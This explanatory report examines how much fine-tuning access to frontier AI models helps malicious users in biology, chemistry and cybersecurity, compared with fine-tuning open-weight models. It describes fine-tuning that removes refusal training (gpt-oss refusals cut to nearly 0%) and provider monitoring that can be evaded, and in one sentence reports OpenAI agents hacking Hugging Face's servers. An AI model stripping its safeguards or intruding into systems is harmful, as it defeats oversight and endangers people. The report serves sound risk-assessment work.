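# The marginal uplift from fine-tuning access to frontier AI models

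## What fine-tuning changes in a model, and why the comparison is made

Fine-tuning is further training of an AI model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Businesses use it to fit a general model to a trade, a house style or a language. A developer can sell fine-tuning as a service on a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given date. A customer with bad intent could use that service to get help with a weapon or a cyberattack. How much the service adds to the danger depends on what the customer could get without it. The obvious alternative is to download a weaker model whose parameters are public and fine-tune that. Researchers call the improvement that a model brings to a harmful task *uplift*. Marginal uplift is the uplift beyond what the best available alternative gives.

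### How developers train a model, and how customers retrain it

A language model consists of billions of numbers, its *weights*, which determine the text it produces for a given input. In the first stage of training, *pretraining*, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of a model's knowledge of subjects such as French grammar or organic chemistry comes from pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that support this, and adds that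 knowledge is hard to remove once learned.

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow or refuse instructions. Developers therefore train it further, and part of this is *refusal training*, which makes the model decline harmful requests without removing the underlying knowledge.

Fine-tuning by a customer uses the same machinery on a smaller scale, and it comes in two main kinds.

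Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. The customer assembles prompts paired with the answers the model should give. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes the remaining steps as uploading the file and starting a job. The training minimises the average of −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to the example answer y given the prompt x. This adjusts the model's weights so that the example answers become more likely. A hospital group might train a general model on a large collection of radiological images in this way.

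*Reinforcement fine-tuning* replaces the fixed answers with a grader, a program that scores the model's responses. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the platform samples several responses to each prompt, has the grader score them, and changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This method suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than demonstrating one. Code is the usual case, and OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* gives the typical criteria as whether the code compiles or passes its tests. A few dozen good examples can be enough for a first trial, but the model must already succeed some of the time, or the training has no successes to reinforce.

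### Removing refusals and adding capability

Either kind of fine-tuning can have two quite different effects, and the argument about marginal uplift depends on keeping them apart.

Suppose a furniture shop runs a chatbot that its supplier trained to decline every question about cooking, although the underlying model's pretraining data included many recipes. If the shop fine-tunes the chatbot on examples that answer questions about soup, the chatbot may well start to answer questions about bread too, even though none of the examples covered bread. The fine-tuning would have removed a refusal and exposed a capability the model already had from pretraining.

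Now suppose the shop's engineers use a private programming language that has never appeared on the internet. The model cannot write it, even if it does not refuse to try. Training on the manual and a few thousand working programs might teach it the language, which would add knowledge that the weights did not hold before.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) treated removing a model's refusals and increasing its capabilities as separate threats. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its researchers fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous an adversary could make it. Training against refusals reduced the refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, while the model kept its scores on GPQA, a general test of graduate-level science. The researchers then trained the model to be more capable in biology and cybersecurity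 specifically.

On Gryphon Free Response, a biology test with long written answers, the released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After the full fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains on their biology tests partly to the end of refusals and partly to increased capability, but these two scores alone can't show how much each contributed. Separating the two effects requires a third model that doesn't refuse and has had no domain training. They built one and reported its results alongside the others.

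The line between exposed and new capability is less sharp than the chatbot example suggests. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines it using a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours the model can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts and computation. Training that makes behaviours in this set more frequent is elicitation, while training that enlarges the set is creation. Under this definition, the type of fine-tuning does not determine which has happened. Supervised training on a stronger model's answers can add behaviour that the weaker model would never have produced, while reinforcement learning may only make a rare behaviour common.

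Their formula for reinforcement explains the second half of that claim. When the training penalises departures from the base model, the best attainable distribution of answers is

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

Here p₀ is the base model's probability of giving an answer, R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. For example, a base model might give the correct answer once in a thousand tries, and that answer might earn one point more reward than the wrong answers. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the model then gives it about 96% of the time. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is only about 7, and the answer remains rare. If p₀ is zero, the product is zero whatever the reward, which is the mathematical equivalent of OpenAI's warning about tasks with no successes.

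A gain from 0.1% to 96% looks like a new skill on any benchmark, even though the model could already do the task occasionally. There is some evidence that much of what reinforcement learning achieves is of this kind. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that a better way of sampling from a base model, without any training, gave results comparable to those of a reinforcement-trained version on tests of mathematics, coding and science. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) also describes increasing evidence that existing methods sharpen what the base model can already do, though it raises the possibility that deliberate exploration could go further. Both papers concern mathematics, code and similar tasks with checkable answers, so they do not show whether the pattern holds for laboratory biology.

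The distinction matters for safety because it affects how easily someone can obtain a capability through fine-tuning. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that a latent capability may need very little data and computation to surface, possibly little enough for people with limited resources, whereas a capability that training must teach requires more of both, in more predictable amounts. A test before fine-tuning may not tell the two apart, since a model with a latent skill and a model without it can get the same score. The researchers propose measuring how much usable information the training writes into the weights. For each training example, they take the model's error on first seeing it and subtract the finished model's average error on fresh examples, then add up the differences. The paper supports this approach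 with proofs and toy models, so it offers a way to frame the question more than a finding about any real system.

If inexpensive fine-tuning mostly elicits capabilities the base model already has, then what a malicious user gains from it depends heavily on those capabilities. This is a reason to worry about fine-tuning access to the strongest models in particular.

### Hosted fine-tuning and downloaded weights

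In *hosted fine-tuning*, the provider runs the training on its own servers. The customer supplies data or a grader and then uses the resulting model over the internet, but never receives the weights, so the provider keeps a good deal of control. OpenAI screens training files automatically before a job can proceed. A provider can also monitor how customers use the finished model, close an account, or withdraw the model. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, and existing fine-tuned models will run only until it retires their base models.

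Monitoring of this general kind has caught people misusing models. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, links Anthropic's discovery that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development to the company's oversight of a closed system. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts. But the controls are far from complete. Casper and colleagues note that several published demonstrations of harmful fine-tuning used providers' own fine-tuning services.

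An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer does not see the data users train it on or the prompts they give it, and cannot close their accounts or recall the model. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then reverted to an earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. One person can also fine-tune a harmful version of an open-weight model and share it with many others.

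Serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models after downloading them takes substantial computing power and expertise, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. The paper concludes that at the frontier this risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Wallace and colleagues similarly assumed an adversary with a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. A hosted service spares its customers most of that work, so it offers a malicious user a stronger model with less engineering, but the provider monitors how the model is used.

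### The question as a choice between two options

The marginal uplift from fine-tuning access is how much further a person with a harmful aim and a given amount of money and skill could get by trying to fine-tune a frontier model than by fine-tuning a weaker open-weight one. To fine-tune the frontier model, they would have to go through its provider and get past whatever checks the provider applies, whereas they could download the open-weight model and fine-tune it unobserved.

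A comparison between a hosted frontier model and an open-weight alternative should fine-tune both. Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but did not give these rivals the same malicious training. They acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals' worst-case capabilities. A study of hosted fine-tuning that did the same would overstate the danger of the frontier service relative to the alternative.

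A large difference is a reason to restrict access, because the provider would be withholding something that a malicious user cannot replace. The provider could then reasonably limit who may fine-tune its best models and on what data.

If the difference is small, restricting fine-tuning protects little, because malicious users can go elsewhere, and it burdens everyone else, including people who fine-tune models for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. CBS News describes a similar problem at Hugging Face, a hub for sharing models. After OpenAI agents hacked into its servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their guardrails misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so it used open-weight models to help with the work. Hugging Face ran into a refusal rather than a limit on fine-tuning, but an attacker whom a provider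 turns away can also switch to open-weight models.

People disagree about whether open-weight models should remain available. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he did not accept that open-weight models make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. The dispute affects the comparison because each stronger open-weight release gives malicious users a better alternative to fine-tuning access, which reduces the marginal uplift without making anyone safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a substantial one. A provider that turns away a suspicious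 customer also loses the chance to observe them, and a comparison of test scores does not account for this drawback.

### Why biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

Research on the question concentrates on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The possible harm in these fields is severe, and attackers are limited partly by their lack of expertise, so a model that supplies it could help them substantially. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, includes the comparison in its definition of "High" capability in biology. The model must give novices meaningful *counterfactual* uplift, meaning help beyond what they would have had anyway.

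In cybersecurity, the worry is more about skilled attackers. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced groups that use AI to scale up their operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and says that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI.

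The fields also present a shared difficulty for any provider that screens its customers, because the knowledge is *dual-use*. The ability to find a fault in a laboratory protocol or a flaw in a program is as useful to an attacker as to a vaccine researcher or a security team. Wallace and colleagues note that fine-tuning for ordinary science could even produce dangerous capability as a by-product. However, dual use makes the subject easier to study, since evaluators can measure much of the relevant skill with harmless substitutes such as protocol troubleshooting and capture-the-flag contests, in which the contestant breaks into a system built for the purpose. These tests of knowledge and skill do not measure how far the difficulty of obtaining materials still stops a would-be weapon maker, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as hard to assess.

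## How marginal uplift is calculated

### Four scores and a subtraction

The calculation needs four scores on the same test of a harmful task:

- F0, the frontier model with its safeguards, as any customer can use it
- F1, the frontier model after a customer has fine-tuned it
- O0, the best open-weight model as its developer released it
- O1, the best open-weight model after fine-tuning

Suppose a malicious user has no way to fine-tune the frontier model. They can still put questions to the safeguarded version, or they can download the open-weight model and fine-tune it. If they choose whichever works better, their score is max(F0, O1), the larger of the two. When the provider opens a fine-tuning service, the user gains a third option and loses neither of the others, so their score becomes max(F1, F0, O1). The marginal uplift from access is the difference:

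max(F1, F0, O1) − max(F0, O1)

Marginal uplift is never negative, because a user can ignore an option that doesn't help. The formula omits O0 on the assumption that anyone able to fine-tune the open-weight model would do so if it raised the score.

Here is an example with invented scores out of 100. The safeguarded frontier model scores 30, because it refuses most of the questions, and fine-tuning raises it to 80. The open-weight model scores 45 as released and 60 after fine-tuning. A developer that tested only its own frontier model would report a gain of 50 points. But the user could have reached 60 with the open-weight model, so the marginal uplift is 80 − 60 = 20 points.

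If the evaluators had not fine-tuned the open-weight model, they would have subtracted 45 instead of 60 and calculated an uplift of 35. The age of the model on offer can matter even more. If the provider lets customers fine-tune only an older model, and it reaches 55, the marginal uplift is zero no matter how much the older model improved, because the user does better with the open-weight model at 60.

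Test scores also have sampling error, and subtracting one score from another increases it. If each of two independent scores is accurate to within 8 points, their difference is accurate only to within about 11 (the square root of 8² + 8²). If the measured uplift is 20, the true uplift could then be anywhere from 9 to 31. If a test is so easy that two models both score close to 100, their scores will show almost no difference even if one model is much more capable.

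### Users who would not take the best alternative

The formula assumes that a user knows about every option, can switch between them freely, and uses only one. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examined these assumptions in a closely related case. They asked whether an AI company can safely weaken its protections once a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. They argue that the total risk of misuse stays the same only if bad actors know about the competitor's model, can switch to it with little friction, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

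The same conditions apply to fine-tuning access. Without it, a user who has never thought of open-weight models would use the safeguarded frontier model. Access takes them from 30 to 80, so the 50-point figure is correct for them. Someone who can run an open-weight model but doesn't know how to fine-tune it starts from 45 and gains 35, unless somebody else has already published a fine-tuned copy. The 20-point figure is correct for a well-informed and well-equipped user. Williams and colleagues think switching costs are probably low in most cases, but they note that moving from a closed to an open model could be relatively costly.

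Combining models can raise or lower the calculated uplift. Suppose the fine-tuned frontier model and the fine-tuned open-weight model together score 88. If pairing the safeguarded frontier model with the open-weight model adds nothing, the baseline stays at 60 and the uplift rises to 28. If that pairing scores 70, the uplift is only 18. Evaluators would have to test the combinations to determine the uplift.

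F1 is the score after a successful attempt, so the average uplift also depends on how often the provider's checks stop attempts. If the checks stop three attempts in four, and a failed attempt leaves the user's score unchanged, an uplift of 20 points per successful attempt averages 5 points across all attempts.

### Performance gap recovered

The comparison can also be expressed as a fraction, which measures how much of the gap to the fine-tuned frontier model a user can close by fine-tuning the open-weight one.

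The measure, *performance gap recovered*, comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know whether a weak supervisor could bring out the full ability of a stronger model. They first fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and measured its performance. They then had the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes the measure as

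PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

The share of the gap recovered is 0 if the large model did no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reached its ceiling. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Changing the training to encourage confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

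For fine-tuning access, the formula becomes (fine-tuned weak − weak) / (strong − weak), where the weak model is the open-weight one and "strong" is the fine-tuned frontier model. This is an adaptation, since Burns and colleagues trained the strong model on the weak model's labels, whereas here the weak model itself receives the extra training. With the invented scores,

(60 − 45) / (80 − 45) = 15/35, or about 43%

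Fine-tuning the open-weight model therefore closes 15 points (43%) of the 35-point gap between that model as released and the fine-tuned frontier model. The remaining 20 points (57%) are the marginal uplift.

The fraction can mislead when quoted alone. Suppose the open-weight model had scored 0 as released because it refused every question, as gpt-oss did on one of OpenAI's biology tests. Fine-tuning it to 60 would then recover 60/80, or 75%, of the gap, although the user's position and the marginal uplift of 20 points would be unchanged. The fraction is also unstable when the gap is small. With the older frontier model that reaches only 55, it is 15/10, or 150%. The fraction is most useful for comparing results across tests with different scales, provided the difference in points appears next to it.

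### The choice of baseline

The best open-weight model is only one possible baseline. The table below gives invented scores for several others and subtracts each from the fine-tuned frontier model's score of 80.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| A person with no AI and no internet | 10 | 70 |
| A person with internet search | 20 | 60 |
| The best model available in 2023 | 35 | 45 |
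| The developer's previous model, fine-tuned | 55 | 25 |
| The best open-weight model, fine-tuned | 60 | 20 |

The rows are comparable only if every score comes from a person doing the task with the help described, rather than from a model answering alone. Even then, the same frontier model appears to add between 20 and 70 points.

Formal risk models tend to start from a baseline without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and then calculates how much their use adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) follows the same order for a set of scenarios, each with its own actor, target and route of attack, such as ransomware against a small enterprise. Measured against a no-AI baseline, the newest model's uplift includes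 everything that AI in general has made possible. An analyst can still isolate the effect of fine-tuning access by calculating the uplift twice, once with access and once without. In the example, AI adds 70 points with the service and 50 without it, so the difference is again 20.

Studies of uplift in weapons and cyberattacks have typically used internet search as the baseline, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper suggests that comparing a new model with other available models could tell us more about the risk of releasing it. But it warns that this practice could let the overall risk grow exponentially, and it rejects judging an open-weight release against the developer's previous one as a slippery slope. If a developer released ten models in a row, each 5 points more dangerous than the last, total capability would rise by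 50 points even though no single release added more than 5.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two types of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. After reviewing developers' safety policies, they conclude that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. They warn that small increments of risk could add up to an unacceptable total if the industry moves toward post-AI baselines. They recommend that developers state their baseline, be more open about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce total risk before it gets too high.

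A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that a developer that holds to a standard set in 2023, for example, could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. A fixed standard also ignores changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. The Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, treats the choice between a fixed and a moving baseline as unresolved.

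Part of the disagreement is about absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total expected harm, while marginal risk is the difference from a baseline. Williams and colleagues note that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and depend on context, which leaves little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. But marginal risk can fall while absolute risk rises. If next year's open-weight model reaches 75 after fine-tuning, the marginal uplift in the example drops from 20 points to 5, even though a malicious user without access to the frontier service can score 15 points higher than before.

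The best open-weight model remains the right baseline for a decision about fine-tuning access, but comparison with it does not show whether the world can tolerate the total uplift, so a developer also needs to track that total against a fixed reference point. Tse and colleagues write that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and other models. They add that a comparison made on the day of release does not settle how much harm an open-weight model could cause later, after others have fine-tuned it. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that credible baselines are harder to set in biology because data are uncertain and laboratory work relies partly on tacit knowledge.

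### The steps of a marginal-risk assessment

A score measures performance on a test, and an argument about risk needs a good deal more. The best-known list of what it needs comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as the additional risk to society from open-weight models relative to existing technologies, closed models or another relevant reference point. Their framework borrows from threat modelling in computer security and has six steps:

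1. *Identify the threat.* Name the form of misuse, explain in general how it would happen, and say who would attempt it and with what resources.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* Establish how much of this misuse would occur without open-weight models.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* These may be technical, like spam filters, or legal, like criminal penalties.
4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* Ask what the models add, given the risk and the defences already in place.
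5. *Consider how easily society could defend against the new risk.* Defences can adapt, and defenders may be able to use the same models.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* These include how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adopt them.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote this framework for decisions about publishing weights. In an assessment of hosted fine-tuning, the open-weight models that anyone can already download count as part of the existing risk in the second step, and the provider's screening and monitoring count as defences. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this, since they accept baselines other than the status quo, and they caution against assuming that closed models are intrinsically safer.

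The framework shows why researchers could look at similar facts and disagree. Open-weight language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the internet. A researcher who skips the framework's second step will overlook this and see a danger that another researcher does not. Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of those six was enough on its own to demonstrate a marginal risk, not that the studies were wrong.

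They also worked through two cases, one of which was the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities automatically. Attackers and defenders had long had tools for this, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open-weight models, so they judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Their assessment dates from February 2024, well before the competition result mentioned earlier, so it is a poor guide to present models.

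The other case was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop and face-swapping programs. But they could fine-tune open-weight image models to depict a specific person, and once someone had shared a fine-tuned model, non-experts could use it easily, sometimes on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk and documented harm. Fine-tuning accounted for much of the difference between the new tools and the old ones.

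The framework's acknowledged limits are that it does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risks and that it covers only kinds of misuse somebody has already thought of. The first step also requires developers to list systematically the ways people could misuse their systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not do this.

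### From a difference in scores to a difference in risk

*CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. In symbols,

R = Σ p(ω) · h(ω)

where p(ω) is the probability of an outcome ω, h(ω) is the harm it would cause, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The marginal risk of fine-tuning access is then R with the service minus R without it. A test score affects this result only so far as it changes the probabilities, and several things stand between the two.

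Some tasks have a threshold below which extra skill is useless. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the distance to a harmful act to a ladder. Every actor starts with some of the rungs, AI supplies a few more, and the missing ones still separate the actor from the goal. Suppose a harmful task becomes feasible at a score of 90. A user who scores 60 with the fine-tuned open-weight model and 80 with the frontier model gains 20 points but still cannot do it. If the threshold is 50, the open-weight model was already good enough, and the frontier model makes no difference to feasibility. The 20 points make the task feasible only if the threshold lies between 60 and 80, and evaluators rarely know where it is.

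Other steps in the attack can also reduce the gain. An attack might have a planning stage and a practical stage, both of which must succeed. If the AI raises the chance of adequate planning from 60% to 80%, but the practical stage succeeds only 5% of the time, the chance of overall success rises by one percentage point, from 3% to 4%. This assumes that the stages are independent and that the model doesn't help with the practical one. A model that helped with both would have a larger effect.

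A rise in likelihood from 3% to 4% is an increase of one percentage point, but it is also an increase of a third, which sounds more serious. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a limit that avoids this ambiguity by capping, in percentage points, how much an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. An increase of one percentage point may be negligible for petty fraud but intolerable for an attack that could kill thousands.

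Marginal uplift also depends on how many people would attempt misuse. A capability that helps nobody with harmful intentions adds no misuse risk, however high the model's score. Experts who could already carry out an attack may gain little, as may novices who would fail at another stage, so most of the effect falls on people between these two groups. Hosted fine-tuning could increase the number of people in between because it requires less engineering, or reduce it if the provider's monitoring deters them.

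Defences reduce the number of attempts that end in harm. Police may interrupt a plot, a company may fix a vulnerability before anyone exploits it, and a vaccine may limit an outbreak. The same frontier model may strengthen these defences, which would offset part of the risk.

Finally, the frontier model's lead over open-weight models lasts only for a time, which a later section measures. A rough calculation puts these factors together:

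additional successful attacks ≈ attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × share that defences miss × years of lead

An example with invented figures assumes ten attempts a year, a one-percentage-point increase in each attempt's chance of success, defences that miss half of the otherwise successful attacks, and a lead of six months. Access would then add a one-in-forty chance of a successful attack over those six months (10 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025). Multiplying that by the harm from one attack gives the marginal risk. If the practical stage succeeded 50% of the time instead of 5%, the result would be ten times as large, even if no test score changed.

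Tests of dual-use capability do not show how much a worrying result would raise the overall risk. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), by Luca Righetti, estimates this for biological attacks, using a simple model built from historical cases, experts' estimates and the frequency of comparable events. The inputs are uncertain, and experts disagree about how seriously to take the threat, so the model is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for making precise forecasts.

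Once a fine-tuned open-weight model also reaches 80, the marginal uplift from the frontier service falls to zero, but malicious users keep whatever they learned or built while the frontier service was ahead.

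## Which frontier models can be fine-tuned, and under what controls

At the end of 2026, the public can fine-tune hardly any of the strongest closed-weight models. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Google offers a recent model, though not its newest. The other large providers mostly offer closed models that are at least about a year old, alongside open-weight models that customers could download anyway.

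### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in three steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there. On 2 July it stopped accepting them from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A version of either model fine-tuned on the last day would run for about a week, unless the customer can arrange dedicated capacity, which OpenAI offers in some cases.

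OpenAI's public fine-tuning service never extended to its latest generations of models. OpenAI lists GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions for supervised fine-tuning, and only o4-mini, a small reasoning model, for reinforcement fine-tuning. All four date from April 2025. However, OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 was in private beta, and that the company was working with dozens of customers before a wider release. OpenAI will retire GPT-5 from its own interface on 11 December 2026, along with any fine-tuned versions there.

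OpenAI gave customers a commercial reason for the closure. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email telling developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better than earlier ones. OpenAI was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning because prompting had become "cheaper and faster". In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one user suspected a shortage of chips instead. OpenAI did not mention misuse in the passages Sawers quotes, so the closure is not evidence that the company had judged the service dangerous.

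### What the other providers offer

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, still offers fine-tuning for GPT-5. It supports reinforcement fine-tuning of the August 2025 version only for customers it invites, while o4-mini is open to all. Microsoft automatically pauses a job when the cost reaches $5,000, and the customer can then choose to resume. The pause protects customers from surprise bills, but it also suggests that an ordinary hosted job costs far less than the seven-figure budget Wallace and colleagues assumed for their adversary.

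Microsoft offers supervised fine-tuning for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families and for several models from other developers, including the November 2024 version of Mistral Large. It has also added open-weight models such as Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B.

Within a year, Google moved from offering fine-tuning on old models to offering it on a fairly new one. In April 2026, Google did not yet let customers fine-tune any Gemini 3 model, and a customer running a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked on Google's forum how to replace it (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). By June, another customer was asking to join a restricted trial with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (*Allowlist request*). On 20 November, Google opened supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash to customers generally, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google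 had launched that model only in September, according to iClarified's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026).

Gemini 3.8 Flash is not Google's newest model. Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes* records the general release of Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November, eight days before fine-tuning opened for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud also offers reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini models in preview. Customers can write the reward function in Python or have another model score the outputs.

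Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers reinforcement fine-tuning through its Bedrock service. It launched the method with its own Nova 2 Lite and claimed average accuracy gains of 66% over base models in *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025). This is a vendor's figure, and it does not show how much fine-tuning would add on a hazardous task. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists two open-weight models added since then, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B. Amazon also sells a deeper form of customisation, Nova Forge, which works only with Nova models. VentureBeat reports that Reddit used it to build a moderation program.

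Customers fine-tune Anthropic's models through Amazon. The July 2026 AWS list of models that can be fine-tuned includes Claude 3 Haiku, a small model released in March 2024, several generations before Anthropic's current ones.

Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, hosts open-weight models on its Tinker service and lets customers control the training procedure, including the loss function that defines what counts as an error. On 15 July 2026 the company released its own model, Inkling. It published the weights and opened the model for fine-tuning on Tinker at the same time, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

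The table shows a leading base model from each developer or service and its age in November 2026.

| Service | Leading base model | Released | Age in months | Who can fine-tune it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 19 | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 15 | Invited customers |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 2 | Customers generally |
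| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | December 2025 | 11 | Customers generally |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 32 | Amazon's customers |
| Mistral, through Microsoft | Mistral Large | November 2024 | 24 | Microsoft's customers |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | July 2026 | 4 | Anyone, since the weights are public |

### What the present services could add

A model's age gives a rough test of whether fine-tuning access to it adds uplift. If open-weight models take L months to match a new frontier model, and fine-tuning helps both equally, then a closed model older than L months gives a malicious user no more capability than an open-weight one. GPT-4.1 would still add something only if L were longer than 19 months, and GPT-5 only if it were longer than 15. The estimates of L in a later section are shorter than both. Models that already trailed the frontier at release, as small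 models such as Nova 2 Lite and Claude 3 Haiku probably did, lose any advantage sooner.

The test is crude because two models with equal general ability can differ a good deal in biology or cybersecurity. It still suggests that most of these services add little or no capability for someone who can fine-tune an open-weight model, though they may help someone who lacks the hardware or engineering skill.

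Gemini 3.8 Flash is the exception among closed models generally available for fine-tuning. It is two months old, so it could well be ahead of the open-weight alternatives on some hazardous tasks, but it could also be behind them because Flash is Google's lighter line of models. To find out, an evaluator would have to fine-tune Gemini 3.8 Flash and the best open-weight model on the same task and compare their scores.

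Inkling's weights are open, so fine-tuning it on Tinker gives a customer no capability they could not get by downloading the weights. The service does make the work easier, and it gives Thinking Machines a chance to notice misuse it would otherwise never see.

We can't tell from this what would happen if a provider opened its best closed model to fine-tuning. In the invented example earlier, the older frontier model added nothing and the newest added 20 points, and both results can be true of the same provider in the same month. Present services are limited to older models, which is a good reason to think they are fairly harmless, but that doesn't justify extending them to a model such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI recommends as the replacement for GPT-5.

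Studies of fine-tuning differ in the kind of access they test. A study that fine-tunes o4-mini through the public interface measures what customers could do with that service, while one in which a developer fine-tunes its own strongest model measures what customers could do if the developer let them fine-tune that model.

### The provider's controls

A provider can intervene at five points, from the customer's application to the retirement of the fine-tuned model, and it sees different information at each.

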